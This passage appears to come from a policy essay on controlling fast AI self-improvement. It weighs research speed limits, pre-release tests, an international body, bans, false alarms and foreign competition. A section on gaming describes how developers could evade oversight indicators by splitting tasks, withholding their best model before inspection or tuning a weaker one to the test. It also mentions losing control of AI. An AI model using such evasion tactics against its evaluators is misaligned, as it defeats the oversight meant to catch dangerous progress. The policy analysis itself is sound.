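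Embedded evaluators would be well placed to read the indicator, because they could follow it from week to week instead of waiting for a report. For now, their access depends on each company's own policy, and according to Mother Jones, they have far less independence than is expected of bank examiners. A law could make access a right, fund the evaluators publicly and let them report to officials without the company's consent. It would still have to specify what evaluators should look for and what should happen when they find it.

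### Speed limits on AI research

Amodei proposes speed limits to deal with this problem. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the industry has to slow down enough to get through the next stage safely.

A speed limit on research would lengthen the window directly. *AI 2027* estimates that getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about 118 years of research at the human pace. With a limit of ten times that pace, it would take nearly 12 years, and with a limit of twice that pace, 59. The 118 years are a rough guess, but even if the true figure were a quarter of that, a tenfold limit would leave almost three years, longer than the 27 months in the first section's example.

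Enforcing such a limit is much harder. METR spent 11 weeks inside one company and could still only roughly estimate its pace of progress. Officials could more easily limit something they can count, such as the computing power that AI agents use for research, and tighten that limit if progress remained too fast. A company could get around the computing limit by making its agents more efficient, so evaluators would still have to keep checking the pace.

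In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's more basic assumption that developers can make the risks very small through careful work and moderate caution. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, slower research would help only if people used the extra time to find something better.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants governments to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, supports the call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). This reverses the usual order, in which a finding triggers the control, because the limit would start now and a later finding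 would end it. Governments would not have to spot the start of an intelligence explosion, but someone would have to decide when the safety research was good enough, and companies would press for early approval.

The effect of a limit on recursive self-improvement also depends on how the term is defined. If it means AI that builds its successor with no human help, the limit would change nothing today, because no company is doing that yet. If it includes any use of AI in AI research, the limit would cover more than 90% of the work at Anthropic. A workable rule would have to draw the line between these definitions, perhaps at tasks that AI leads.

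### Tests before release

Hassabis's proposal comes closest to an ordinary regulator. He would model his standards body on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and technical experts would staff it. Its safety benchmarks would be the indicator, and a model would have to pass them before going on the market. Reviews would start up to 30 days before release. They would be voluntary at first and become mandatory only once the tests had proved reliable.

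A review tied to release can come late, and it would never cover Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web. Hassabis's review body could fix this by starting its review when a company first uses a model for its own research. Thirty days may be enough to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but METR's experience suggests this is too short to measure how much the model speeds up research.

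### An international body or a ban

In late September a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel describes it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks alone, and says that world leaders have called for an international institution. Such an institution could measure the same indicator in every country, which would help ease the fear that rivals are cheating. It would need authority to enter laboratories in the United States and China, but the two governments have so far announced only a channel for discussing incidents.

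Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban already in force needs no trigger, so it avoids the risk of setting a threshold too high and, in principle, has no recognition delay.

In practice, though, a ban needs most of the parts of a trigger. An inspector cannot wait until superintelligence exists to find out whether a company has broken the law. The ban would have to cover something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or AI that leads most of a company's research. Someone would have to choose that indicator, set the threshold and measure it. Companies would fight hardest over this measurement, because a ban is the strongest action available.

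### False alarms

Alarms for rare events are often wrong even if the test is good. In an invented example, officials take 40 readings from AI companies, and only one comes from a company that has crossed the threshold. The test detects 90 per cent of real crossings and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other readings. On average it would produce 0.9 true alarms and 3.9 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Halting a company's research at every alarm would be very hard to defend.

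The best response to the first alarm is a small step, such as sending in a second team with a different test of the same accuracy. About two thirds of the cases flagged by both tests would be real, and the government could then impose a temporary limit while it investigated further. This works only if the two tests are wrong in different cases, and two coding benchmarks would probably be wrong in the same ones. The second test also takes time, so the first threshold has to be low enough to allow for it.

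### Gaming

Companies may also manipulate the indicator. A developer facing a limit at 50 per cent could split its projects into smaller tasks and record a person as leading each one. It could stop using its best model just before an inspection, or tune a weaker one to the official test. Even a company with no bad intentions has to choose how to grade ambiguous tasks, as Anthropic does.

Evaluators could make thresholds harder to game by comparing several records that are difficult to falsify all at once, such as computing bills, logs of agents' work and the scores of unreleased models. They could also inspect without notice and interview staff in private. Some gaming would remain, but tax authorities and bank examiners face the same problem and still collect taxes and find failing banks. Evaluators need to be more independent of a company when it would lose more by crossing a threshold.

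### Foreign competitors

Amodei and many American officials worry that if American companies slowed down, China would overtake them. This objection applies mainly to slowing down, because a company can measure how fast research is moving and let officials see the result while losing very little of its lead.

The size of the lead roughly limits how long a real slowdown can last. If American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace to half that of their Chinese rivals, the rivals catch up in a year. Export controls on chips might extend that time, which is why Amodei wants to keep them. A longer slowdown needs an agreement, and Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could show whether each country was using its chips as it had promised. Without that, a government might reasonably set the trigger but make the strongest action conditional on what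 its rivals do. Its policy would then have the same exception that the companies wrote into theirs, and would be weak in much the same way.

### The cost of delay

Slower AI research could also delay new medicines and cheaper energy, and leave more people in poverty in the meantime. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, gives these benefits as a reason not to stop. The loss is real even if nobody can identify the patients whom an earlier drug would have saved.

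The drawbacks of a control depend on what it restricts. A limit on AI that develops new AI would leave doctors and drug companies free to use every model already on sale, and much of the benefit from those models has yet to arrive because organisations adopt them slowly. The main drawback would be a longer wait for better models. Miotti's ban would rule out anything that only superintelligence could achieve for as long as the ban lasted. Supporters of a ban can reply that losing control of AI could prevent those benefits permanently, whereas a ban would only delay them. The strength of that reply depends on how strong the case is that the danger is real and that the ban would prevent it.
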